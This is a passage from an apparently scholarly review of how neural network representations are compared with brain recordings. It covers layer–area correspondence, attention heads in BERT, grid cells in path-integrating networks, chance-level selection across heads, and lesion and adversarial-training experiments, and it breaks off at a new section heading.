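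They also followed models through training. In the vision models, alignment reached about 85 per cent of its maximum after a fifth of the training. In the language models, it levelled off after about a tenth, when performance on two benchmarks had reached only half of its final value. The preprint suggested that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards better performance, but the version accepted at the 2026 ICML conference, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, calls them a correlate of learning that emerges early. It adds that its language results reflect how models represent the meaning of images, because the brain data come from people looking at photographs.

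The conference version supports the order of events with Granger tests, which check whether the past values of one quantity improve predictions of another beyond those based on the other's own past. Past alignment predicted later performance more reliably than the reverse, but a common cause could produce this result. Benchmark scores often stay near chance until a model has learned several things at once, so almost any measure that improves steadily from the start will rise before they do.

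The early plateau is a problem for the contravariance argument. If hard tasks push networks towards the brain's solution, alignment should keep rising while the hardest abilities develop. But the language models acquired much of their measured ability after overall alignment had levelled off, and alignment in their middle layers fell somewhat. These results fit better with Höfling and colleagues' suggestion that moderate alignment may come from general features suited to the statistics of natural images, which any competent system would learn. Systems that solve the task differently could all build on those features. Höfling and colleagues also cite evidence from Linsley and colleagues (2025) that alignment no longer rises as vision models perform better. Cao and Yamins could reply that such models are now learning things that no primate needs, so the brain and the network no longer face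 the same task.

### Whether unusual solutions count

Supporters of convergence can argue that the steered networks are irrelevant because convergence is a claim about the networks that ordinary training produces. The likelihood ratio depends on how often such a network would score highly without sharing the brain region's role, and a network that exists only because somebody searched for it barely affects that frequency.

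This reply works for comparisons between trained networks, but less well for comparisons with brains. Suppose a task has a thousand kinds of solution, and ordinary training always reaches one of the same ten, each equally often. Two trained networks will then share a kind one time in ten. If the brain's way of learning is equally likely to reach any of the thousand, the brain will share a kind with a given network only one time in a thousand. Agreement between networks would then reflect only their training method and provide no information about the brain.

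Huang and colleagues have some evidence that training method matters in this way. They steered a small vision transformer towards a larger one and raised the average CKA between them from 0.78 to 0.96, while the small network kept 96 per cent of its answers on the images used to constrain it and about 90 per cent on new images. The two networks can therefore perform the task while being much more alike than training makes them. The experiment that steered a network away from itself shows that they can also be much less alike, so something other than the task must determine how similar training makes them.

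The alternative solutions also seem stable once reached. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the steered memory networks, the networks stayed close to where they were and did not return to the usual solution. They ran this test only on the small memory task, so larger networks may behave differently.

Whether unusual solutions count against convergence therefore depends on why training avoids them. If the reason is specific to gradient descent, which trains nearly all these networks, we can't expect brains to avoid them too. If the reason also applies to brains, convergence could be real even though the task doesn't require it. Noise in the weights is a good candidate, because synapses fluctuate too, and in linear networks that noise favours solutions with a single similarity structure. *Not all solutions are created equal* suggests this as one source of similarity between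 brains and networks, but warns against assuming it without a specific justification. A supporter of the convergence argument would have to show that such a pressure acts on the brain region in question and leads to the solution that trained networks find.

### Stricter tests

Several groups have tried to make the comparison stricter. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes that a model must match behaviour and also resemble a brain as closely as another brain does.

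Höfling and colleagues applied the second part of this standard to their 47 models and found that whether a model passed could depend on the measure. The best models matched or exceeded the average agreement between pairs of people in almost every region with regression, but fell well short with RSA. The RSA score of the largest V-JEPA 2 model, which learned from video without labels and was among the best aligned overall, ranged from 0.30 of the person-to-person score in a face-selective region to 0.86 in area V6.

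A network can pass with regression and still miss much of the brain's signal. The human standard is how well one person's recordings predict another's, and both sets of recordings contain noise, whereas a network's activations contain none. Suppose two people have identical signals and half the variance in each recording is noise. Their recordings will correlate at 0.50. A network that correlates with the true signal at 0.75 will correlate with each recording at 0.53, so it will beat the human standard while missing 44 per cent of the signal's variance. Höfling and colleagues also computed a stricter reference, in which the average of nine people predicts the tenth. They suggest that this less noisy reference may be the more meaningful target.

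According to Höfling and colleagues, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), by Thobani and colleagues, aims to find measures that are specific without being prohibitively strict. Researchers can test for both properties using data from real animals. One-to-one matching between neurons is too strict if two healthy animals fail it in the same brain area. A very flexible map is too loose if it predicts IT from V1 as well as it predicts one animal's IT from another's. Researchers can run both checks before testing any network, so they can justify their choice of map without regard to which network it favours.

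Höfling and colleagues propose alignment pattern analysis, which uses the relations between brain regions. They take one person's V1, for example, and measure how similar it is to each of the 19 visual regions in another person. These 19 scores form V1's alignment pattern. They then compute a network layer's pattern in the same way and correlate the two. A layer that works like V1 should resemble V1 most, its neighbours less and distant regions least.

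These patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. For six of the 19 regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between regions, estimated from scans of 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict. No network reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA models ranked highly on ordinary scores but reproduced the patterns poorly for most regions. Requiring a model to match the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern left far fewer candidates for most regions.

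The pattern score has a weakness, which an invented example with three regions shows.

| | V1 | V4 | IT | Correlation with V1's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Network A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Network C | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.0 |

All three networks have the same score for V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. The pattern of scores across regions correctly separates A from B, because B resembles V4 more than V1. But C gets a perfect pattern score even though it is almost as similar to IT as to V1, because a correlation doesn't depend on how steeply the scores fall. Comparing the sizes of the differences as well as their order would reveal C's mismatch.

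Alignment patterns still compare only responses, so a network could reproduce all 19 relations without using the information as the brain does. They also have the same problems as the measure used to build them.

Researchers can first try a stricter test on networks for which they already know the right answer. When a network takes the place of the brain, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, a good test should identify the matching architecture. Its result should also stay the same when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights change in ways that cancel out. Han and colleagues also recommend stimuli designed to separate particular mechanisms. To distinguish local from dense wiring, for example, a researcher could show two shapes far apart in an image and check whether the response to one depends on the other. An early layer with only local connections cannot produce that dependence, even if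 it predicts responses to ordinary photographs well.

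## Moving from a whole layer to a single component

Most brain scores describe a whole layer, but many claims about function concern something smaller, such as an attention head or a unit that fires like a particular kind of neuron. A layer's score is weak evidence about any one of its parts. Even for whole layers, the best-known claim, that successive layers match successive brain areas, depends on what counts as a match.

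### Layers and brain areas in the same order

In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 683 categories. They showed 118 new photographs to the network and 15 people, and used RSA to compare each layer with the people's fMRI and MEG recordings. Early layers resembled only the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, where visual processing in the cortex begins. Later layers resembled areas further forward.

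Later layers also tended to match later brain activity, with a correlation of 0.35 between a layer's number and the time of its best match. This correlation came from the last four layers. Among the first four, the relationship was weak and negative. The researchers repeated the analysis with networks that were untrained or trained on something else.

| What the network learned | Correlation between layer number and time of best match |
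| --- | --- |
| To classify objects | 0.35 |
| To classify scenes | 0.44 |
| To match photographs to randomly assigned labels | −0.01 |
| To classify images of noise | −0.04 |
| Nothing (random weights) | −0.60 |

All of these networks resembled brain activity to some extent, and the untrained one resembled V1 better than the object classifier did. The layers matched the brain's visual areas in the right order only in the two networks that had learned real categories. The order is therefore better evidence than the level of the scores. Later units respond to larger parts of the image, but that alone can't explain the order, since it is equally true of the untrained network.

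Neighbouring layers have similar RDMs, so a brain area that matches layer 5 will usually match layers 4 and 6 too. Cichy and colleagues used partial correlations to isolate what was unique to each layer and still found in the fMRI data that earlier layers matched earlier visual areas and later layers matched later ones.

Not all networks that recognise images well have this order. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, measured it in 29 trained networks and found that networks that recognised images better had a less brain-like order. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* (Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe, 2023) describes a study of 14 architectures by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam. The lower layers of several networks fully captured the representations in lower visual areas, but no network fully captured the representations of real-world objects in higher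 areas.

### Driving a network with brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, argue that such comparisons measure only the variance that a layer and a brain area share, much of which may be unrelated to recognising objects. They propose a stricter test. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, the network should still reach the right answer when the area's activity replaces the layer's activations.

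They used the image classifier VGG-16. For each pairing of area and layer, they fitted a linear map W from brain responses to the layer's activations, and then computed

output = g(Wr)

where r is the brain's response to an image not used in the fitting and g stands for all the network's later layers. If r came from someone looking at a car, the network should answer "car" without receiving the image.

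In two human fMRI datasets, activity from every visual area, even V1, drove the network best when fed into a late layer. Recordings from macaque V4 and IT gave the same result, although for these Sexton and Love measured how closely the network's output matched its output for the image itself. When they analysed the same macaque recordings with Brain-Score's regression, however, they found the usual match between the order of the areas and the order of the layers.

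Sexton and Love suggest that IT sends object category information back to earlier areas. Most V4 activity would still reflect simple image properties, which dominate an ordinary brain score, while a smaller part would carry the category. In a Granger test with 10-millisecond steps, spike counts in V4 predicted later spike counts in IT before the reverse was true. When the test instead used how well each area's activity could drive the network correctly, IT predicted V4 first. This supports the feedback account, though a Granger test can't rule out a third area that drives both.

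Sexton and Love ran two checks to address the objection that early layers are harder to drive because they need fine detail that a few hundred noisy voxels can't supply. When they used the image's pixels in place of brain activity, the earliest layers worked best, so the method does not inherently favor late layers. They also added random noise to the activations and found that later layers removed it rather than amplifying it.

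Neither check fully answers the objection. The pixel data had no measurement noise, unlike the fMRI data. Also, unlike random noise, a regression may lose the same fine detail from every image, and later layers can't restore detail that never reached them. Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to show it. That is fair, but it also means that V1's failure to drive an early layer is weak evidence that the two don't correspond. There is stronger evidence that activity in early visual areas contains information about object categories that a late layer can use, though this doesn't show whether the brain uses that information there.

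### What a layer's score leaves open about its parts

If a layer has two heads, A and B, that together predict a brain region's response s perfectly, their separate contributions could still be almost anything. In the table, n is a signal that is unrelated to s and has nine times the variance of s.

| Invented layer | Explained by A alone | Explained by B alone | Explained by both | Added by B to A |
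| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies: A = s, B = s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cancelling: A = s + n, B = n | 10% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

In the layer of copies, both heads carry the same information. Each predicts the region perfectly on its own, so removing either one leaves the score unchanged. A researcher who measures only what each head adds to the other would conclude that neither matters.

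In the cancelling layer, the regression subtracts B from A, which removes n and leaves s. B carries no information about the region, but it gets as large a weight as A and appears to add 90 per cent of the explained variance. Neither head contains the difference between A and B, and the network may never compute it.

A head can also carry information that nothing downstream uses. A transformer keeps a running total of activations for each token. It multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the result to this total, which later components read through their own weights. If those weights map part of a head's contribution to zero, that part has no effect on the network's behaviour, but a regression can still use it to predict brain activity.

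Whole transformer layers are also hard to interpret because the running total lets a late layer hold much of what earlier layers computed. *Making sense of transformer success* points out that convolutional networks at least vaguely resemble the hierarchy of the visual pathway, whereas nothing in a transformer's design does. This is one reason to look at attention heads instead.

### Predicting the brain from attention heads

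Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of this kind in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*. They used BERT, a bidirectional language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories.

Each head turns every token's activations into three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the others, and uses the results to weight their values:

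z = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the token's query, K and V hold the keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a query, which is 64 in BERT. The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. In "hatch the secret plan", a head that links verbs to their objects would give "hatch" a large weight when it processes "plan", so z for "plan" would consist mostly of the value of "hatch".

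Kumar and colleagues call z the head's transformation. Transformations have two advantages over a layer's activations. They carry all the information that passes from one word to another, and each belongs to a single head. A researcher can't separate a layer's final activations by head, because BERT's later processing combines the heads' outputs.

For each 1.5-second scan, the researchers gave BERT the words heard during the scan and in the 30 seconds before it, then averaged each head's transformation over only the words heard during the scan. They held out continuous stretches of each story and used separate ridge penalties for word rate, phonemes and silence. Because of these choices, much of the criticism of earlier work does not apply to these results.

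Together, the transformations predicted activity in the language areas about as well as BERT's ordinary activations did, and better than parts of speech and grammatical labels. They were also more specific to particular layers. The layer that best predicted each language area was, on average, 7.2 for transformations and 8.9 for ordinary activations.

### Which heads go with which brain areas

Kumar and colleagues scored each head by fitting one regression to all 144 heads and then predicting the held-out data with only that head's weights. In the layer of copies, this method would give both heads a perfect score, and in the cancelling layer it would correctly give B a score of zero. But a head's weights still depend on which other heads are in the regression. With four time delays, the regression had 36,864 predictors from BERT, while the longest single story had only about 356 scans. The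 ridge penalty therefore strongly affected how the regression divided weight among heads that carry similar information.

The researchers next measured the total size of each head's regression weights in each of 192 small patches of the language areas. Two principal components accounted for 92 per cent of the variation across patches in the size of these weights, not in brain activity. One component had a correlation of 0.65 with how far back a head looks in the text. Heads that look back further had larger weights in prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas, and early-layer heads that look back only a short way had larger weights in posterior temporal areas.

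As a control, the researchers shuffled features between heads in the same layer. The 92 per cent fell to 17, and the correlation with look-back distance fell to 0.26 at most. The pattern therefore depends on how BERT groups features into heads. That pattern may still have a simpler cause than shared computation. A head that averages over many earlier words probably changes slowly, and a regression tends to give slow features more weight in brain areas whose activity is slow. Shuffling also breaks up the slow heads, so it can't separate these explanations. A stronger control would replace each head with an average of fixed word vectors over the same distance.

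Kumar and colleagues also tested whether heads that carry grammatical information predict the brain better. For each head, they trained a classifier on its transformation to detect whether a scan contained a given grammatical relation, such as a direct object. They then correlated the classifier's accuracy with the brain score across all 144 heads. They call this correlation shared functional specialisation.

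The correlation varied between regions. In posterior temporal cortex, it was significant for direct objects, objects of prepositions and clauses that complete a verb. In the angular gyrus and the middle frontal gyrus, it was high for most relations. The medial prefrontal areas showed almost no correlation, although the transformations as a whole predicted activity there. Broca's area, which researchers have long associated with grammar, showed a correlation for only one relation. The correlations disappeared when the researchers shuffled features between heads, and also in an untrained BERT.

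The within-layer shuffle is an important control because it preserves differences between layers, so the result can't merely reflect middle layers being better at both tasks. But some heads may carry more information of every kind, which would raise both their accuracy on all the grammatical relations and their brain scores. The high correlations across most relations in the angular gyrus seem to fit this explanation. A researcher could check by subtracting each head's average accuracy over all the relations and testing whether the remaining differences between relations still correlate with the brain scores.

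Even if the correlation survives that check, it describes a trend across 144 heads and doesn't identify the role of any single head. Kumar and colleagues found no one-to-one mapping between heads, grammatical relations and brain areas, and they don't regard the transformations as mechanistic models of the brain. The pattern also changed with the model. GPT-2 predicted brain activity about as well as BERT overall, but its correlations were higher and less specific to particular regions.

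### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Research on navigation has provided the hardest test of claims about single units. A grid cell is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex that fires when an animal reaches any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the space around it. Grid cells come in modules. Cells in one module share the same lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. The entorhinal cortex sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells each fire at one or a few locations. Many researchers think that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

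Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported units with grid-like firing in a network trained on path integration. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) compared networks of this kind with recordings from mice. The best networks explained nearly as much of the variance in one mouse's entorhinal activity as recordings from other mice did. Together, these results seem to show that a network trained on a task the brain performs develops units that respond like the brain's cells.

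In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the grid-like units came from other modelling choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most networks could estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained grid-like units, even though a network counted if just one of its units had a high enough grid score.

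The result depended on how the network was trained to represent position in its output. Grids did not appear when the output was a set of coordinates, or when each output unit had to fire in a simple Gaussian bump around its own location. They appeared when each bump also had an inhibitory surround, but only for a narrow range of shapes.

A theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, helps to explain why. Roughly, hidden units develop the spatial frequency that dominates the correlations among the target outputs. In one dimension, the strength of frequency k in a bump of width σ is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2), which is greatest at k = 0. A flat pattern therefore dominates, and no grid forms. Now subtract a second bump, twice as wide and half as high. With σ = 1, the strength becomes

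f(k) = exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 0.96, so a pattern that repeats every 6.5 units of distance dominates. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. If the two bumps have the same height, the flat pattern dominates again.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this dependence in their networks. The width of the target bumps set the grid spacing, so the spacing was the programmer's choice rather than a prediction about the brain. Almost every network had only one module. Several papers described targets with equal heights, which produced no grids when Schaeffer and colleagues tried them. The published code used a different formula, which did produce grids.

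They then searched closely within the range where the theory allows grids. Of 1,086 runs with targets made from two bumps, one did as well as networks trained with the published code. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did not. When the researchers gave the output units varied widths and several firing locations each, as real place cells have, the networks still estimated position accurately but had no grid cells.

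### The replies and what remains in dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues dispute this analysis in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* and compare the simulations with their earlier theory. In a later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they report that networks trained to path-integrate develop hexagonal grids if their firing rates can't be negative. They also report that trained networks fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models do.

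The theory predicts grids only under certain conditions, so a defender can say that thousands of networks outside those conditions are no evidence against it. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that nothing periodic appeared outside the predicted range, but object that most networks inside it also failed to produce grids. A further paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), maintains that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately.

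Both sides therefore accept that the targets matter. The remaining question is whether the targets reasonably describe what the entorhinal cortex has to produce. If place fields were uniform bumps with inhibitory surrounds, the emergence of grids would be an impressive prediction. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place fields vary in size and shape and have no such surround.

Path integration may still be part of the explanation. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what grid cells are for, grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration. If path integration weren't required, place cells with several randomly placed firing fields would be more efficient. On this account, training on path integration alone shouldn't be expected to produce grid cells, because a network under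 no pressure to be efficient could learn many other codes.

Finding grid-like units in a network does not show that they do its path integration. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2023 study in *iScience* that attributes path integration in virtual agents to toroidal cells, another kind of unit, rather than to grid cells. If that is right, a unit can look just like a neuron with a known role while the network relies on other units for that role.

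Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the high scores on mouse recordings reflect dimensionality, because a network whose activity varies in more independent directions gives the regression more independent signals to combine. They retrained the five architectures that Nayebi and colleagues had used and found that those with higher-dimensional activity had the higher published scores, though they caution that this is not yet strong evidence. Whatever explains the scores, a population can predict the entorhinal cortex well even if few of its units are grid cells, so a high score for the population can't support a claim about those units.

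Schaeffer and colleagues think comparing whole populations is safer than comparing single units. A network that has to find ripe apples will need some representation of round red things, and so will an animal. How that representation is spread over individual units depends on the training method in the network, and on energy use, wiring and evolution in the animal. They expect single units to match single neurons only when the task allows almost no other arrangement.

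### The best of 1,200 heads

A researcher who reports only the best-scoring head inflates its score, just as she would by reporting only the best layer, but she has far more heads than layers to choose from. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, 25 in each of its 48 layers. Suppose she uses each head to predict a brain region's responses to 243 sentences, the number in one of the passage experiments, and that no head has any real relation to the region.

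If the sentences are independent, the heads' scores are independent, and each prediction comes from a regression that did not use that sentence's response, then each head's correlation varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√242, or 0.064. The largest of 1,200 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.3 standard errors above the mean, so the best head will correlate with the region at about 0.21.

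A correlation of 0.21 over 243 sentences has a p-value of about 0.001 when tested on its own. Dividing it by 0.32, the noise ceiling that Schrimpf and colleagues estimated for the passage data, gives 0.66. A paper could therefore report that one head reaches two-thirds of the noise ceiling even if that head has no true relationship to the brain data.

The assumptions are not quite realistic, and they err in different directions.

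| Effectively independent heads | Effectively independent sentences | Best correlation by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 243 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 243 | 0.16 |
| 1,200 | 81 | 0.36 |

Similarity between heads slightly lowers the chance level of 0.21, while similarity between sentences from the same passage raises it much more. Averaging each head's score over many voxels or people lowers it, because chance correlations partly cancel. Parra scored individual heads on these 243 sentences but averaged over voxels, so 0.21 is not the chance level for those results.

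As with layers, held-out selection removes the bias. The researcher does all the fitting and tuning and chooses the head on about half of the passages, then scores only that head on the rest. If no head has a real relation to the region, the best one will still score about 0.29 on the first half, which has fewer sentences than the full set. Its expected score on the second half is zero, because the luck that got it chosen doesn't carry over to new sentences. If the chosen head has a real relation to the region, the second half gives an unbiased estimate of it.

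This doesn't guarantee that she chooses the right head. Suppose one head has a true correlation of 0.20 and the other 1,199 have none. With 122 sentences, that head will have the highest measured correlation only about 15 per cent of the time. If she instead repeats the choice in every fold of a cross-validation, different folds may pick different heads, and the average score then describes her selection procedure rather than any single head.

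A researcher can choose a component without using its brain score. Kumar and colleagues first picked the attention head that best detected each grammatical relation, then compared its brain score with that of the relation itself. They repeated the comparison with heads that other researchers had identified from larger collections of text. Neither choice used the brain data, so neither could inflate the brain score.

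If she wants to test all 1,200 heads, she can shuffle the brain responses between passages, keeping each passage's sentences together, and record the best head's score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best score gets by chance, without assuming that the heads are independent.

### What would support a role for one head

Suppose someone claims that a particular attention head links verbs to their objects, and that an area of posterior temporal cortex does the same. Even if the head scores high on data that weren't used to select it, the claim needs four further kinds of evidence.

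The head should be selective, responding to the link between verb and object much more than to other relations or to the words themselves. The brain area should show the same preference on the same sentences. A head's name is poor evidence of this match. The survey *Attention heads of large language models* classifies heads with a four-stage framework based on human cognition, but a head can get such a label without being compared with a brain. Labels also depend on the test. Earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues linked direct objects to head 10 in layer 8 of BERT, but in their own stories, head 11 in layer 6 detected them best. A head that attends to objects may not be the one whose output best indicates that an object is present.

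The head should also explain unique variance, meaning variance in the brain's responses that the nuisance features and the other heads do not explain. Unique variance can be misleading, as the two invented layers show, so the researcher should also report how much variance the head explains alone. If the head does well on both measures, neither copying nor cancelling is a likely explanation.

Brain scores can't show whether the head has a downstream effect. If it links verbs to objects, disabling it should make the network worse at tasks that depend on those links and leave other abilities mostly intact. Researchers have already run this kind of test on language-selective units. An easier preliminary check is to score the head's output after it passes through the matrix that writes it to the running total. If the score falls sharply, it depended on information that the head barely passes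 on.

Finally, the result should recur when the same architecture is trained again from different random weights. Head numbers don't correspond across training runs, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The researcher therefore has to write down a criterion in advance, such as accuracy at linking verbs to objects in ordinary text, and find the head that best meets it in each run. If those heads predict the same brain area every time, training reliably produces a component that matches that area. A match that appears in only one run in three, as the grid cells did in the closest search by Schaeffer and colleagues, may be an accident of the starting weights.

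## Intervening on the network and on the brain

An intervention can show whether a component affects an outcome or only correlates with it. For example, the sound of a heartbeat can predict blood flow, but muffling the sound would leave blood flow unchanged. Observation gives P(outcome | activation = a), the probability of an outcome when a component happens to have activation a. An intervention gives P(outcome | do(activation = a)), the probability when the researcher sets the activation to a, regardless of what would normally have caused it. The two can differ whenever something else influences both the component and the outcome.

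Researchers who compare networks with brains intervene in three main ways, and each supports a different claim.

| What the researcher changes | What she measures | What success supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A component of the network | The network's performance | The network uses the component for that task |
| The stimulus, to raise or lower the response that the network predicts | Brain activity | The network's predictions hold for new and extreme stimuli |
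| The stimulus, while keeping the network's activations the same | Whether people also treat the old and new stimuli alike | The network and people ignore the same differences |

A new stimulus affects every brain area that processes it, so activating a region with a sentence doesn't show what the region contributes to understanding. That evidence comes from injury and direct stimulation. Damage confined to the language areas, for example, severely impairs language but largely spares arithmetic, reasoning and the ability to work out what other people believe. Disabling a network component with the same causal role should produce a similar pattern.

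### Disabling language-selective units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language-selective units in 18 language models using the localiser that neuroscientists use on the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of nonwords, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. An eight-billion-weight LLaMA model has 131,072 such units, with 4,096 in each of its 32 layers. They used a t-test to compare each unit's responses to the two kinds of stimulus, and defined the model's "language network" as the units that most favoured sentences.

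The researchers then disabled these units in ten models. As a control, they disabled the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. The table gives five models' average scores, in per cent, on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% of units disabled, language-selective | 1% disabled, language-selective | 1% disabled, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
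| Gemma-2B | 70 | 45 | 38 | 60 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 76 | 69 | 37 | 73 |
| Falcon-7B | 70 | 65 | 42 | 69 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 77 | 75 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT2-XL | 71 | 69 | 58 | 69 |

On one benchmark, the model must pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Removing Gemma-2B's language-selective units lowered its score from 81 to 52 per cent. Models without these units also produced gibberish when asked to continue "The quick brown fox", while models with randomly chosen units removed mostly continued it as usual.

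These units clearly matter for language, but it is much less clear whether they matter only for language, because a language model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input and therefore fails at any task put into words. In a university news article by Peterse (2025), Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, compares the damaged models to stroke patients who lose language and keep everything else, but adds that the team didn't test this. Damage that disabled the whole model would also ruin its grammar, so the comparison with patients needs a task that the damaged model could still pass. A first test could use sums written only in symbols.

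The random units may also be too weak a control. Language-selective units cluster in certain layers, whereas random ones come from all of them. Some units in trained transformers have far larger activations than the rest, and disabling a handful of those can severely disrupt the output regardless of what they respond to. A stricter control would draw units from the same layers as the language-selective ones, with similar average activations but no preference for sentences.

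*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) shows why the choice of control matters. It applied the same method to mathematics and to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, in 11 language models and five that also take images. As controls, it disabled random units and the units least active during the task. Disabling the least active units sometimes did more damage than disabling the selected ones, and disabling the mathematics units often harmed theory-of-mind performance more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did.

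AlKhamissi and colleagues also found mixed results outside language. Only three of their ten models showed specialised units for demanding reasoning, and only four showed them for theory of mind. Some of the negative results mean little because the intact models had little room to get worse. On the four-option mathematics test, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, LLaMA-2-7B scored 28 per cent and Falcon-7B scored 25.

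A contrast between sentences and nonwords is too coarse for most claims about a single component, such as one head's role in linking verbs to objects. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used narrower contrasts to locate the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They report that these units causally support the models' performance. Different types of agreement used the same units, a pattern researchers could look for in the brain.

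The original study also compared the two sets of units with brain recordings. The language-selective units responded most to sentences and least to scrambled nonwords, as the brain's language network does. The method had selected them for roughly that difference, so the intermediate conditions are more informative. Responses to scrambled real words and to grammatical sentences made of invented words fell in between, again as in the brain. The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

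When the regression used very few units, language-selective units predicted the brain's language network better than random units did. The advantage lasted up to 0.0625 per cent of a model's units on the passage data, with whole passages held out, and up to 0.25 per cent on another dataset of 1,000 separate sentences. Surprisingly, it was no longer significant in either dataset with 1 per cent of the units, even though disabling the language-selective 1 per cent severely impaired the models and disabling a random 1 per cent did little in most of them.

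Two sets of units can therefore have similar brain scores but very different effects on what the network does. This is probably because 1 per cent of the LLaMA model is about 1,300 units, and a regression can recover widely spread information from almost any 1,300 units. Ten models may be too few to detect a small remaining advantage in brain score, but an advantage that small would still poorly predict so large a difference in effect.

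### Training a network to lose its match with the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the brain score itself and looked for effects on language. They started with BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model. They trained each further on text that people had read in a scanner, either a chapter of *Harry Potter* (eight readers) or eleven stories from a radio programme (six readers). The training minimised

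L = 0.1 L_words + 10 L_brain

L_words is the usual penalty for predicting words badly. L_brain is the average of −r² over voxels, where r is the correlation between the recorded activity and the predictions of a linear layer added to the network. The added layer learns to predict brain activity as well as it can. A "gradient reversal" step between this layer and the rest of the network flips the sign of each correction, so the network's own weights change to make brain activity harder to predict. The resulting network should still predict words but carry less information about brain activity.

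For comparison, the researchers trained a second network the same way, but with the brain images shuffled. They kept a pair of networks only if the first network had a significantly lower brain score than the second and the two didn't differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the pairs for six of the eight readers met both conditions.

They then ran a benchmark of more than 200 datasets. For each one, a small classifier tries to detect a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. A network won a dataset only if it did significantly better than its partner. Across all models and recordings, the misaligned networks won significantly fewer datasets. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training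 had lowered the brain score less. Averaged over all combinations of model and recording, no single area of linguistics, such as syntax or semantics, showed a significant difference.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their own selection rule makes that hard to accept. These networks' task is to predict words, and a pair qualified only if the misaligned network did so about as well as its partner, at least on the text used in the scanner. A separate classifier could read less from the misaligned network's activations, but a network may carry information that it never uses.

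The shuffled control also leaves another explanation open. Training against correctly ordered images gives the network particular information to discard, whereas training against shuffled images does not, because they have no consistent relation to the text. The network and the reader have only the text in common, so the network can lower its brain score only by discarding information about the text, some of which may be as simple as word length. Losing that information could be enough to make a network fail the benchmark's test of sentence length.

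A better control would replace the brain images with artificial recordings that are generated from properties of the text and are as predictable from the network as the real ones. If training against the artificial recordings did equal damage, the deficits would come from losing information in general. If training against the real recordings did more damage, the real recordings would contain information especially useful for language.

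Merlin and Toneva also trained networks to predict brain activity better. These networks outperformed the shuffled-image networks in every setting, which fits their conclusion, but training on shuffled images may have harmed the latter. Compared with the original pretrained models, the brain-trained networks did better in most settings and worse in some. The experiments show that some information useful for predicting these readers' brain activity is also useful for detecting linguistic properties. They don't show that the match itself has a function. When Huang and colleagues steered a vision transformer, its Brain-Score changed while nearly all its classifications stayed the same, which is a reason to doubt that a match must have a function.

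### Playing games without a reasoning trace

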